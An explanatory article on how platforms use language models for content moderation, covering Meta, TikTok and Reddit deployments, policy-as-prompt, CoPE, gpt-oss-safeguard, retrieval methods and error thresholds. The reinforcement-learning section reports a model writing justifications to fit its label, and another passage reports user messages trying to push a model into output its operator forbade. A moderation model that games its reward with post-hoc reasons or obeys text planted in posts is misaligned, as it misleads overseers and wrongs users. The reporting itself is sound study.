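# Content moderation by language models on social platforms: wrongful removals, missed violations and changing norms

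## How platform moderation works and where language models entered it

Content moderation means checking what people post on an online platform against written rules and acting on what breaks them. The rules are the platform's policy, and any action under them is enforcement. Removal is the best-known kind of enforcement, but the legal definition of content moderation in the European Union's Digital Services Act, quoted in *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (Wisniak, 2025), also covers demotion (showing a post to fewer people), cutting off a post's income and suspending an account.

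Platforms automated some moderation long before language models existed. The simplest tools are filters that search for forbidden words. Trained classifiers, which are programs that learn from labelled examples, came into use around 2016, according to *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* (Bernard, 2025). Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, are the newest addition. Platforms still use the older tools, so a company that announces "AI moderation" may mean a classifier, a language model or both.

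### From upload to appeal

TikTok has published a fairly detailed description of how a post moves through moderation, partly because California law requires it to. A 2022 state law makes social media companies file a report on their terms of service twice a year, according to the California Attorney General's *AB 587* page.

When a user uploads a short video to TikTok, automated systems examine its images, sound, title, description and keywords before anyone else can watch it. If they find nothing, the video goes live, according to TikTok's *Terms of Service Report* (2026), which covers the second half of 2025. If they find a possible violation, they send the video to a human moderator, or remove it when their confidence is high. TikTok keeps automatic removal for what it considers clear-cut cases, such as nudity and youth safety. Software detects known images of child sexual abuse without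 interpreting them, by comparing a digital fingerprint of the upload with lists that child-protection organisations maintain.

TikTok may review a video again after it goes live. Another user may report it, or TikTok's systems may send it to moderators because it has become popular. Platforms differ in how much they search for violations themselves and how much they wait for reports. In January 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would focus its own searches on illegal and high-severity content and rely more on reports for less severe violations (Meta, *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025*, 2025). Meta uses both people and software to handle reports. Where the software can analyse the content, it acts or declines to act automatically, so a person may not see the report.

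Judging a post and acting on it are separate steps. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a second system that determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to reviewers. A company can therefore change what happens to users' posts by adjusting only the second system. TikTok's options include leaving a video up but barring it from the For You feed, the stream of recommendations through which most viewers would find it. It can also make the video harder to find in search, warn the user, suspend features such as direct messages, or ban the account.

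TikTok then notifies the user, gives a reason and offers an appeal, which goes to a human moderator. At Meta, reviewers mark which policy a post violates, and the company uses those labels to train its detection systems, according to its *How technology helps prioritize review*. A reviewer's mistake can therefore affect how the software classifies later posts.

Of the content that TikTok's automated systems removed in 2024, over 96% came down before anyone had viewed it. This figure indicates how quickly the systems act on what they catch, but not how much they miss.

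### Company rules and community rules

On TikTok, Facebook and Instagram, the company that runs the platform writes one policy for all users and enforces it through its own staff, contractors and software. Reddit, by contrast, consists of more than 100,000 communities, each with volunteer moderators who write its rules and remove content that breaks them. Paid employees, called admins, enforce a sitewide policy that applies on top of these local rules, according to Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report (Q3 2023)*. Discord, a chat platform made up of separate servers, also relies on moderation by its communities.

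Reddit's volunteer moderators removed over 81 million posts and comments in a single reporting period, by Reddit's own count. Many of those posts broke no sitewide rule and were just off-topic or badly formatted. Automated tools already carried out 68.6% of the removals, or about 55 million. The main tool is AutoModerator, or Automod, which acts on words and patterns that the moderators specify.

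Whether a removal is a mistake depends on whose rules are used to judge it. A forum for historians on Reddit may correctly delete a joke under its own rules even if Reddit's sitewide rules permit it. Communities also have unwritten norms about what they accept or reject. Long-standing moderators know these norms, but a system given only the written rules lacks them.

### What a filter, a classifier and a language model each do

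The comment "Anyone bringing snow on Saturday? Will pay." might break a rule against buying and selling illegal drugs, because "snow" is old slang for cocaine, but the writer could also mean actual snow.

A keyword filter checks a comment against a list of words or patterns and reports whether it matches. If the list contains "cocaine" but not "snow", a comment that uses "snow" to mean cocaine passes. If a moderator adds "snow", the filter also catches comments about skiing that mention snow. Filters are fast, cheap to run and easy to inspect, since anyone with access to the list can see why a comment matched. TikTok still describes its keyword lists as "foundational" to how it checks text.

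A trained classifier gives a comment a score, such as 0.72 for "drug sales". To build one, a company has people label many past posts as violating or permitted, and a learning program finds statistical patterns that distinguish the two. The classifier may learn, for example, that "snow" near "will pay" is suspicious, a pattern no single keyword captures. The training data doesn't include the rule itself. Wisniak points out that most machine-learning moderation learns from how people have applied the policy, and that this additional layer produces many inconsistencies. If the labellers misunderstood the rule, the classifier reproduces their misunderstanding. If the company rewrites the rule, it has to collect new labels and retrain the classifier before the change takes effect.

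A language model can read a rule alongside a comment and return a verdict in words, with a reason if the platform asks for one. This is called policy-as-prompt, a prompt being the text a model receives as its instructions. The platform can add context, such as that the comment appeared in a group for skiers. It can also edit the rule and have the model apply the new wording the same morning. Bernard reports that Dave Willner, a former Facebook executive and OpenAI's first head of trust and safety, sees this speed as one of the main attractions. Willner compared current policy development to "designing airplanes without a wind tunnel", because a company cannot test new wording until reviewers or classifiers have spent months learning it.

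A language model's verdict can depart from a policy's wording because the model also draws on associations from the huge body of text it was trained on. Willner and a colleague, Samidh Chakrabarti, found serious drawbacks in off-the-shelf models. They then built a smaller one, COPE, and trained it on many different policies, each paired with the outcomes it should produce, to reduce the influence of prior conceptions. A platform may also train a language model on its reviewers' past decisions. The model then learns the reviewers' habits from those decisions, much as a classifier does, even if the prompt includes the policy's text.

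Language models also cost more to run. Wisniak writes that the industry therefore plans to keep using basic automation for easy material such as spam and to send more complex cases to language models.

### Counting the errors in 100 posts

Suppose that a platform receives 100 posts, that 10 of them break its policy, and that its systems remove 12.

| | Breaks the policy | Permitted by the policy | Total |
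|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Left up | 2 | 86 | 88 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The 4 permitted posts that the platform removed are false positives, or over-enforcement. The 2 violating posts that it left up are false negatives, or under-enforcement. Precision is the share of removals that were correct, here 8 out of 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of violations that the platform caught, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Prevalence is the share of all posts that break the policy, here 10%. Platforms often measure prevalence as a share of views instead of posts, so a violating post with a million views counts more than one with few.

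Raising precision usually lowers recall. A platform that removes only the posts it is surest about will make fewer wrongful removals but miss more violations. Precision also depends on prevalence. The system in the table wrongly removes 4 of 90 permitted posts and catches 8 of 10 violating ones. If only 1 post in 100 broke the policy and the system removed the same share of each group, it would remove about 4.4 permitted posts and 0.8 violating ones per 100 posts. Its precision would drop to about 15%. Real prevalence is often much lower than 1%. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07 to 0.08% for the second quarter of 2026.

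Policy drift is a growing gap between what a policy is now meant to forbid and what the model enforces. Suppose the company in the 100-post example relaxes its rule so that 3 of the 8 posts the model correctly removed are now permitted, but the model does not change. Only 5 of the 12 removals are now correct, so precision falls from 67% to 42%. Drift can also start when users adopt a new code word that the model does not connect with the rule, or when the company replaces the model with one that interprets the same rule differently.

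### Who uses language models, as of late 2026

Meta has publicly gone furthest in using language models for moderation. According to Wisniak, the company said in February 2024 that it had started testing language models that it had trained on its Community Standards, the policy for its platforms. It was also using such models to take posts out of the queue for human review when it was highly confident that they broke no rule. In January 2025 it added language models as a "second opinion" on some content. By May, according to an NPR story carried by WYSU (2025), it was describing models that performed better than humans "for select policy areas".

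Meta made the larger commitment on March 19, 2026, when it announced that it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" across its apps over the next few years, in each case once they had consistently performed better than its current methods (Meta, 2026). It would rely less on the outside firms that employ many of its reviewers. The systems would take over repetitive reviews of graphic content, and areas such as drug sales and scams where offenders keep changing their tactics. They would work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas the earlier coverage was about 80 languages. According to a companion page, *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (Meta, 2026), staff would make some decisions, including the final one when a user appeals against a disabled account, and would handle reports to law enforcement.

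Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) calls the new enforcement systems language models, although neither of the earlier texts does. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) supports that description, giving a test of "the latest generation of large language models" as an example of the advanced AI the company was trying out. The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, read the plan the same way. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcomed its potential but worried about language models "effectively deciding what speech should stay on platforms", and urged Meta to publish its test results.

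In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that the change was moving faster than "the next few years" suggests. Citing four people with knowledge of the matter, it said that language models had taken over about half of Meta's human review requests, for advertisements as well as posts. For some types of content, human review might fall by more than 90% by the end of the year. These details come from a Chinese summary of the report, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), which dates the takeover of the first half to 2026. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates it to 2025. The later date is more plausible, because Meta wrote in March 2026, in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, that it was only beginning to deploy the new systems.

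"Half" refers to review requests, which are items that would otherwise have gone to a person, and most posts on Facebook never generate one. The 90% figure applies only to certain types of content, though the headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, misstates it as a share of the workforce. Jobs are still being lost, and heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) describes contract companies losing their renewals first. It also reports that Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and has told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark, and that the training material included reviewers' past decisions on appeals. The Financial Times put the savings at billions of dollars a year. Meta disputes that cost is the motive and points to quality, citing internal tests in which the models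 made fewer errors than people.

In November 2026, some Meta employees told the Guardian that layoffs had left "skeleton teams" and that the automated systems handle nuance badly, especially outside English (bdnews24.com, *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences*, 2026). Meta rejected the criticism and said that it "began experimenting" with more advanced AI earlier in the year (Dupré, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, 2026). If the Financial Times's sources are right, "experimenting" understates the use of a system that was handling half of all review requests by June. Meta's own enforcement report for the first half of 2026 also treats the models as working tools, crediting "deploying LLMs to close enforcement gaps" for a fall in adult nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025.

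TikTok appears to be at an earlier stage. It described itself as "piloting" language models in its *Q3 2025 Quarterly Safety Report* (2025) and as "starting to use" them in the California filing of April 2026. In one use it describes, a model that handles both video and text extracts the factual claims from a clip so that moderators can check them more quickly, and the moderators still make the decision. But according to a Wall Street Journal report that Bernard cites, TikTok had announced in August 2025 that it would lay off moderators in favour of AI. TikTok's figures for "automated technology" combine keyword lists, image recognition, classifiers and language models, so nobody outside the company can tell from them how much of the work the language models do.

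Reddit's Rules Hub, announced in August 2026, gives volunteer moderators a tool that uses language models to judge whether a post or comment matches the intent of a community's rule, whereas Automod looks for words and patterns. Moderators choose whether a suspected violation goes to them for review or is removed automatically, Android Authority (2026) reports. The tool is optional. Reddit had tested it in over 700 communities and planned a wider release later in the year. Rules Hub and two other new systems will eventually take over the enforcement work that communities now give to Automod, though The Next Web (2026) notes that Automod's other functions will stay. Of the deployments described here, Rules Hub is the clearest case of a model working from the rule itself, and thousands of amateurs write those rules. For its sitewide policy, Reddit's 2023 filing referred to "automated tooling",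 which could be any of the three kinds.

There is less evidence about other platforms. Willner has suggested that language models could support community moderation like Discord's and the customizable moderation on the social network Bluesky, but this proposal does not show that either platform lets a language model make decisions. In April 2025 Wisniak found "hardly any available information" on who was using language models for moderation. Since then Meta, TikTok and Reddit have each confirmed some use. Even the California filings contain less than the legislature intended, because a federal appeals court ruled against the part of the law that required companies to report on particular categories of content, and TikTok omits those disclosures.

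## How a language model turns a written policy into a decision

Suppose a platform has this rule: "Do not insult other people. You may repeat an insult to report or criticise it." A user posts: "My manager told a customer she was thick as a plank. Takes one to know one."

The post begins by quoting the manager's insult to complain about it, which the exception allows, but ends by turning the same insult on the manager. One moderator might decide that the exception covers the whole post, and another that it covers only the quotation. Whoever wrote the rule probably didn't think about posts that do both.

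A platform that uses a language model to judge this post can give the model only the rule, train it on earlier decisions, or have software look up similar posts that people have already judged.

### Putting the policy in the prompt

Policy-as-prompt is the simplest method. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, a study from Meta, write the model's input as a single text with three parts:

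input = instruction + policy + content

For the manager post, the instruction might be "Decide whether the post breaks the policy. Answer true or false." The content can include more than the post. Liu and colleagues' template has slots for the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts. It also splits the policy into numbered steps for the model to reason through and specifies an answer format that other software can process.

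The model processes the whole input together and computes how probable each possible next word is, whereas a conventional program would look up the rule and test its conditions one at a time. The verdict is "true" if that word is probable enough. When the model writes out its reasoning first, the verdict also depends on that reasoning. For example, the model will probably permit the post if its reasoning begins with "the author is criticising the manager's insult", but will probably find a violation if it begins with "the author calls the manager stupid".

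*Policy-as-Prompt*, a 2025 paper from Spotify by Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, considers how this method changes the work of people who write policies. With trained classifiers, policy authors write guidelines for human annotators, who test them on hypothetical cases and report ambiguities. Individual annotators still make mistakes, but these partly average out over a large set of labelled examples. Policy-as-prompt has no such set, so the prompt has to convey every nuance. Policy authors also can't inspect how the model has interpreted a rule, so they have to compare its verdicts with people's and revise the prompt by trial and error. If the model gets the manager post wrong, they may not be able to tell whether the cause is the rule's wording, the model's interpretation, or both.

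Palla and colleagues also worry that platforms will come to prefer rules that models handle well. A platform could replace the exception in the example with "This includes insults that you are quoting." A model would probably apply that rule more consistently, but the platform would also delete complaints that quote a rude manager's insults.

### Small changes in wording

Palla and colleagues tested how much the form of a policy matters, using 2,115 playlist requests that people had typed into a music platform and moderators had labelled. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, sort the requests into categories such as hate, self-harm and "not violating". They then rewrote the policy in five styles, keeping its meaning nearly the same.

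Accuracy was highest when the policy had sections and bullet points, and lowest when it was wordy. It also changed with the policy's file format, such as JSON or XML. Length alone didn't explain the low accuracy, because average accuracy rose when the researchers expanded one-line definitions into full guidelines with additional facts and examples, although some categories benefited more than others. In the manager case, a sentence about posts that both report and return an insult would probably help, but three sentences on why insults are hurtful probably wouldn't.

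Two of the rewritten policies, one more concise and one with altered punctuation, had almost the same overall accuracy (78.97% and 78.90%) but led to different verdicts on some requests. A company that compared only the averages would have no reason to prefer either version, even though its choice would determine what happened to some users' posts.

The order of a policy's text can also affect the decision. Palla and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which moving the relevant information within a long input made models perform worse. An exception in the middle of a twenty-page policy may therefore have less effect than the same exception near the start or the end.

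Larger models were less sensitive to the style of the prompt, but even among the most capable ones tested, accuracy on hate speech differed by about five percentage points between two styles with nearly the same overall accuracy. The effects are probably smaller now, because the models of late 2026 are much stronger than GPT-4o-mini. The results also may not carry over in detail to arguments on social platforms, because playlist requests are a narrow kind of content.

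### Models trained to apply any policy

Some developers have trained models specifically to apply whatever policy a user supplies. In October 2025, OpenAI released two such models under the name gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download and run. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), each model takes a policy and a piece of content, writes out its reasoning and gives a conclusion. One setup, described in Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard*, puts the policy in the system message, the part of the input reserved for the operator's instructions, and adds a short instruction that makes the reply end in "VIOLATION" or "SAFE".

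The design comes from Safety Reasoner, a tool that OpenAI uses internally. To build it, OpenAI had a model label content according to given policies, and rewarded the model when its judgments matched those of human experts. OpenAI wanted the model to learn how a policy leads to a verdict, so that it could apply policies it had not seen in training.

In the hardest test in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), a model had to judge each text under several policies at once, and its answer counted as correct only if every verdict was right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model was correct 46.3% of the time, compared with 32.5% for the general-purpose model it was built from, 43.2% for the much larger GPT-5 (in its "thinking" version) and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. This scoring method gives lower figures than scoring each verdict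 separately. A model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven policies, with independent errors, would get all seven right only 48% of the time.

The other tests used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall and is high only if both are high. The platform in the earlier 100-post example, with a precision of 67% and a recall of 80%, would have an F1 of 0.73. On a moderation dataset that OpenAI published in 2022, both gpt-oss-safeguard models scored 0.83 and GPT-5 scored 0.80. On ToxicChat, which consists of messages to a chatbot, they scored 0.79 and 0.80, slightly below GPT-5's 0.81. Specialised training let a fairly small model roughly match a much larger one, at least on this kind of text.

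OpenAI also says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the model is too slow and expensive to run on everything users post. It adds that the model's written reasoning may contain invented material, including standards that are not in the policy it was given. For example, the reasoning for removing the manager post might cite a ban on workplace gossip that the platform doesn't have.

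A post may also manipulate the model's verdict, because its text is part of the model's input. In one OpenAI test, user messages tried to make a model produce a phrase that its operator had forbidden. The attempts failed 51% of the time against the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model, compared with 64% against the model it was built from. The test used a chat setting, so these figures don't directly show how often a post could change a moderation verdict.

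CoPE, the small model that Willner and Chakrabarti built, is meant to judge by a policy's wording rather than by preconceptions. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes training the model on the same content under policies that contradict each other. The manager post, for example, is a violation under a rule that bans even quoted insults, but is permitted under a rule that bans only insults aimed at someone in the conversation. A model that has only learned that "thick as a plank" is rude will get one of these wrong, so it has to use the policy's text to get both right.

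This training works only if each policy has one clear answer for each piece of content. The team found unclear passages with a procedure it calls binocular labelling:

1. A person drafts a policy, and a language model rewrites it in different words with the same meaning.
2. An AI labelling tool applies both versions to the same content.
3. People review only the items on which the two versions led to different labels, and use them to clarify the policy.
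4. The team repeats the process until the labels from the two versions closely agree, with an F1 above 0.9.

Step 3 would turn up items like the manager post, and the team might then add, "This exception does not cover insults of your own." Binocular labelling uses the sensitivity to wording that Palla and colleagues measured. If a harmless rewording changes the verdict, the policy probably has a gap.

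The team compared CoPE with GPT-4o, OpenAI's main general-purpose model in 2024:

| Type of content | CoPE: precision / recall | CoPE: F1 | GPT-4o: precision / recall | GPT-4o: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 89% / 93% | 0.91 | 97% / 78% | 0.87 |
| Hate speech (Ethos, an outside dataset) | 80% / 88% | 0.84 | 91% / 78% | 0.84 |
| Toxic speech | 93% / 87% | 0.90 | 64% / 89% | 0.75 |
| Sexual content | 96% / 83% | 0.89 | 95% / 72% | 0.82 |
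| Self-harm | 83% / 93% | 0.88 | 84% / 93% | 0.88 |
| Harassment | 69% / 78% | 0.73 | 100% / 17% | 0.30 |

CoPE matched GPT-4o with only 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which Chakrabarti and colleagues put at about 1% of the size of the leading models. That is impressive, but the team created most of the test labels with the same process as the training labels, which probably favours CoPE. The two models tied on Ethos. CoPE did worst on harassment, and the team doesn't know whether the cause was inconsistent data or the difficulty of the subject.

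CoPE outputs a 0 or 1 without giving reasons, and the team has tested it only on English text. They also left out policies that depend on whether a claim is true or what an author intended. That would exclude the example rule, since "to report or criticise" refers to the author's purpose. The platform could change the exception to "You may repeat an insult if it is in quotation marks and you name the speaker." This is easier to apply, but it changes what the rule permits. The manager post has no quotation marks, so even its first sentence would now be a violation.

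### Training on one platform's decisions

Gpt-oss-safeguard and CoPE are meant to work with anyone's policy. A large platform can instead train a model on its own policy and its experts' decisions. Liu and colleagues did this for three moderation tasks drawn from real Meta data. They identify the tasks only by number.

According to Liu and colleagues, policy staff usually begin by labelling a few hundred examples themselves. Getting from there to a few thousand good labels usually takes several months, because expert reviewers need a couple of months of training and then produce a few hundred labels a week.

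The standard way to use such labels is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the answers it is shown. The Meta team mainly studied reinforcement learning. Here the model makes several attempts at the same post, each with its own reasoning and verdict. A scoring rule gives each attempt a reward, and the training program compares it with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

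Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the experts decided that the manager post is a violation, and three of four attempts reach the same verdict. If a correct verdict scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average score is 0.75. The three correct attempts get an advantage of about 0.58, and the wrong one gets about −1.73.

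When Liu and colleagues rewarded the model only for its final label and not for its reasoning, its explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Many became nearly empty statements followed by "True" or "False". The explanations also contained fewer factual errors, but Liu and colleagues attribute this mostly to the shorter texts, which made fewer claims that could be wrong. They found that the model was increasingly writing justifications to fit the label.

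They then used a reward with four equally weighted parts:

- **Accuracy:** whether the verdict matches the expert's label.
- **Format:** whether the reasoning and the answer have the required structure.
- **Length:** whether the explanation falls within a target range.
- **Rubric:** whether the reasoning applies the policy correctly, as judged by another language model or from criteria that people have annotated.

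For the manager post, one rubric criterion might be that the reasoning addresses "Takes one to know one" separately from the quoted insult. An attempt would get only half the reward if its label and format were right but its explanation was too short and failed the rubric.

On one task, the small open model Qwen3 8B had an F1 of 0.49 when the reward covered only accuracy and format. Adding the length reward made no difference, but adding the rubric as well raised F1 to 0.61. The uncertainty ranges overlap (0.41 to 0.58 before, 0.51 to 0.71 after), but a second model improved by a similar amount, from 0.47 to 0.60, so the gain is probably real. For both models, only 54% of flagged items were violations. The paper reports an F1 of 0.87 for Qwen3 8B on the same task in a separate experiment, so the comparison is better evidence about the reward than about how accurate such a system can be.

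A good rubric score also doesn't prove that the stated reasoning produced the verdict. Liu and colleagues point out that moderation has no tool that can check each step of an argument the way a compiler can check code.

Reinforcement learning needed few labels, which may be the most useful finding for a platform. Models trained this way on a few hundred examples (661 for one task and 200 for another) often matched or beat models trained on tens of thousands through supervised fine-tuning. A company could therefore start with the labels its policy staff write when they define a new standard. This result comes from one 7-billion-parameter model and three undisclosed tasks, so other platforms may not see the same advantage.

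Meta's result is consistent with OpenAI's warning that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of examples can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. Meta's models were trained on the platform's decisions, though they needed little of this training, while gpt-oss-safeguard works directly from the policy without any.

### Deciding by similar past cases

A platform can also show the model how moderators ruled on similar posts. To find those posts, software converts each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Posts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the software can search for the closest matches.

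*Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of this kind from Meta. The system keeps a library of examples labelled safe or unsafe, each with a short explanation. For every new text, it retrieves the two closest safe examples and the two closest unsafe ones, and passes all four to a language model trained to use them. For the manager post, a safe example might be "My boss called the intern useless in front of everyone," and an unsafe one "My boss is as thick as a brick."

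This approach is attractive because a company can add examples to the library and see the effect within minutes or hours, whereas retraining a model takes days or weeks. Chen and colleagues tested this on a dataset unlike their training data. When they added examples similar to the new data, a score combining precision and recall across all thresholds (1 is perfect) rose from 0.23 to 0.79. However, they built Class-RAG to screen requests to generative AI systems and didn't test it on social media posts.

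Chen and colleagues also tested whether the model follows the examples by swapping all the labels in the library. The model's verdict changed from "safe" to "unsafe" for 99.5% of the safe texts, but changed in the other direction for only 12.3% of the unsafe texts. They attribute the difference to the earlier safety training of the underlying model, Llama 3. The result suggests that a platform could easily make such a system stricter by adding examples, but would have more trouble making it more permissive. For example, the model might keep flagging posts like the manager one even if the platform decided they were acceptable.

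CaseLaw, a newer system, takes the final decision away from the language model. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, developed it at Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social platform also known as RedNote. It works as follows:

1. A language model called NoteCap converts the post into a structured summary. It copies out suspicious phrases word for word and adds the post's main claim, topic, subtopic and type of expression.
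2. Another model turns the summary into an embedding.
3. The system retrieves the 16 most similar cases from a library of 40,000 that already have labels.
4. Each retrieved case casts one vote for its own label, but only if it is similar enough to the new post. Every case has its own similarity threshold, and cases with subtle violations have higher ones.
5. The label with the most votes wins. If no case is similar enough to vote, the post goes to a person.

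In the manager example, an ordinary summary might be "The author complains that a manager insulted a customer", which leaves out the part that could break the rule. If the summary instead copies "Takes one to know one" word for word, the system can find other posts that return an insult. Suppose 10 of the 16 retrieved cases are similar enough to count in the vote, and moderators judged 7 of them to be violations and 3 to be permitted. CaseLaw would then classify the manager post as a violation.

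Lu and colleagues tested CaseLaw on posts about conflict between men and women, which Xiaohongshu's moderators sort into four levels of risk. Its precision and recall, averaged over the four levels, were both about 84%. A version of Class-RAG scored about 79%, a model fine-tuned on the platform's labels about 77%, and a model given only the policy about 50%. CaseLaw also lost little accuracy when the policy changed and the team relabelled the affected cases.

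These results come from the system's own developers, who tested it on a single platform and mostly on one subject. The low score for the policy alone may partly reflect conventions that Xiaohongshu's moderators share but that its policy doesn't spell out. Past cases can convey such conventions, which is an advantage of the method, but a test that depends on them is a poor measure of how well a model can follow a written rule.

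CaseLaw also depends heavily on the size and balance of its library. Its average F1 was 0.84 with 40,000 cases but 0.64 with 1,000. It fell to 0.69 when the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, because common labels tend to get more votes. Lu and colleagues' description of the method as "training-free" applies only to policy updates, since they first had to train NoteCap on 100,000 annotated posts.

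### When equally accurate systems disagree

A post like the manager example can get a different verdict from an equally accurate system, or from the same system on another day. Researchers first measured this in older classifiers. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained the same toxicity classifier 40 times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines some of the model's starting values and the order of its training examples. They kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as a published model. For more than 34% of the test texts, at least two of these versions gave opposite verdicts. With a second type of classifier, the figure was about 23%.

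The seed has nothing to do with the policy, so the verdicts on these texts were arbitrary. The classifiers gave conflicting verdicts on 38% of statements about race but on only 20% of misogynistic or misandrist ones. They sometimes disagreed even about texts that all the human annotators had agreed on.

These percentages probably overstate the problem for ordinary posts, because a text counted if even one of 35 versions gave a different answer from the rest, and the researchers deliberately chose difficult datasets. The classifiers, which Gomez and colleagues call large language models, were small models that never received a written policy. The figures are therefore little direct evidence about policy-as-prompt, for which the main evidence is the Spotify experiment with its two equally accurate prompts.

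A language model can also give different verdicts on the same case, because it usually chooses its words partly at random. Liu and colleagues ran Qwen3 8B six times on each of roughly 700 training examples, before any reinforcement learning. For about 9% of the examples, the six verdicts were not all the same. The team had increased the randomness in some runs, so a platform using ordinary settings would probably see less variation.

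Further training can reduce this inconsistency. On another of Meta's tasks, a model with only supervised fine-tuning was right 72% of the time with a single attempt. When the team sampled 32 attempts per post, at least half were correct for 77% of posts. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 82% and 83%, because the model was consistent enough that extra attempts added very little.

Most recently, Lu and colleagues tried replacing NoteCap with three general-purpose models: GPT-6.1-sol, Gemini-3.1-Pro and Qwen-3.8-Max. Each summarised the same 5,000 posts five times. The five most similar cases changed between runs for 7.6% to 22.6% of posts, depending on the model and whether the posts were safe. A change in the retrieved cases doesn't always change the verdict, and overall precision and recall typically varied by less than one percentage point. But individual verdicts can change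 even when these averages are stable, if errors move from one post to another. With NoteCap, the five most similar cases were the same in every run. That would make CaseLaw's verdict on the manager post repeatable, but the verdict would still be wrong if moderators had mislabelled the cases used to decide it.

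## Scores, thresholds and the limits of real-time decisions

Most of the systems described so far can give a post a score between 0 and 1 as well as a verdict. With a language model, software can derive the score from the probabilities the model gave to "true" and "false" as answers. The platform sets a threshold and acts on posts that score above it.

### One million posts

Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 posts and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, break its policy. Its system flags 95% of the violating posts (its recall) and 1% of the permitted posts (its false positive rate).

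| | Breaks the policy | Permitted by the policy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,940 posts the system flags, 950 are violations, so its precision is about 9%. If the platform removes everything the system flags, it deletes more than ten permitted posts for every violation it removes, and 50 violations still stay up. Users who complain about censorship and users who complain about ignored abuse can therefore both be right about the same system.

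To reach 90% precision while still catching the 950 violations, the system could flag only about 106 permitted posts:

950 ÷ (950 + 106) ≈ 0.90

That is a false positive rate of about 0.01%, or one error in roughly 9,500 permitted posts. Even checking a rate this low is difficult, because a test with 10,000 permitted posts would produce about one error on average and could easily produce none or three by chance.

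*Watch Your Language* (2023) tested GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on Reddit comments and found that its precision, the share of flagged comments that moderators had removed, fell sharply when violations were rare. Precision was 83% on a test set with equal numbers of removed and permitted comments, but 6.2% on live comments from 62 communities, whose moderators removed about 2% of comments on average. The lower share of violations explains most of the fall, since it alone would reduce precision to about 9%. The 6.2% figure is probably too low, because moderators overlook many comments that they would have removed. In an earlier study of another tool, Crossmod, Reddit moderators would have removed 95% of the flagged comments that they had left up.

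### Choosing a threshold by the cost of errors

Let p be the probability that a post breaks the policy, c_FP the cost of removing a permitted post, and c_FN the cost of leaving up a violating one. Removing the post is a mistake only if it is permitted, so the expected cost of removal is (1 − p) × c_FP. The expected cost of leaving it up is p × c_FN. Removal is the better choice when

(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN

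which rearranges to

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

The general principle behind this rule is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost, as *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) explains.

Suppose a platform considers deleting a permitted post four times as bad as leaving up a mild insult. With c_FP = 4 and c_FN = 1, it should remove a suspected insult only if p is above 4/5, or 0.8. Missing a credible threat of violence is much worse. If the platform rates that error 196 on the same scale, the threshold falls to 4/200, or 0.02. It would then delete some posts with almost a 98% chance of being jokes, song lyrics or something else harmless.

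Platforms have milder options than removal, and each one adds a threshold. The following costs for a suspected mild insult are invented, but they show how the thresholds arise:

| Action | Cost if the post is permitted | Cost if it breaks the policy | Cheapest when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave up | 0 | 1 | below 0.50 |
| Add a warning label | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.50 to 0.67 |
| Demote | 1 | 0.4 | 0.67 to 0.88 |
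| Remove | 4 | 0 | above 0.88 |

Demotion is used for the middle range of scores because it does less harm than removal when the system is wrong and still prevents some of the harm from a post when the system is right. Having this option also raises the threshold for removal from 0.80 to 0.88, since the platform now has a reasonable alternative for posts it is fairly sure break the rules.

If a human review counts as a loss of 0.4 and reviewers always decide correctly, review has the lowest expected loss for every suspected insult with p between 0.4 and 0.9. Labels and demotion would then be useful mainly when there are too few reviewers, or while a post waits for one. The suspected threat would be worth reviewing once p reached 0.002, and a platform might hide such a post until someone has looked at it.

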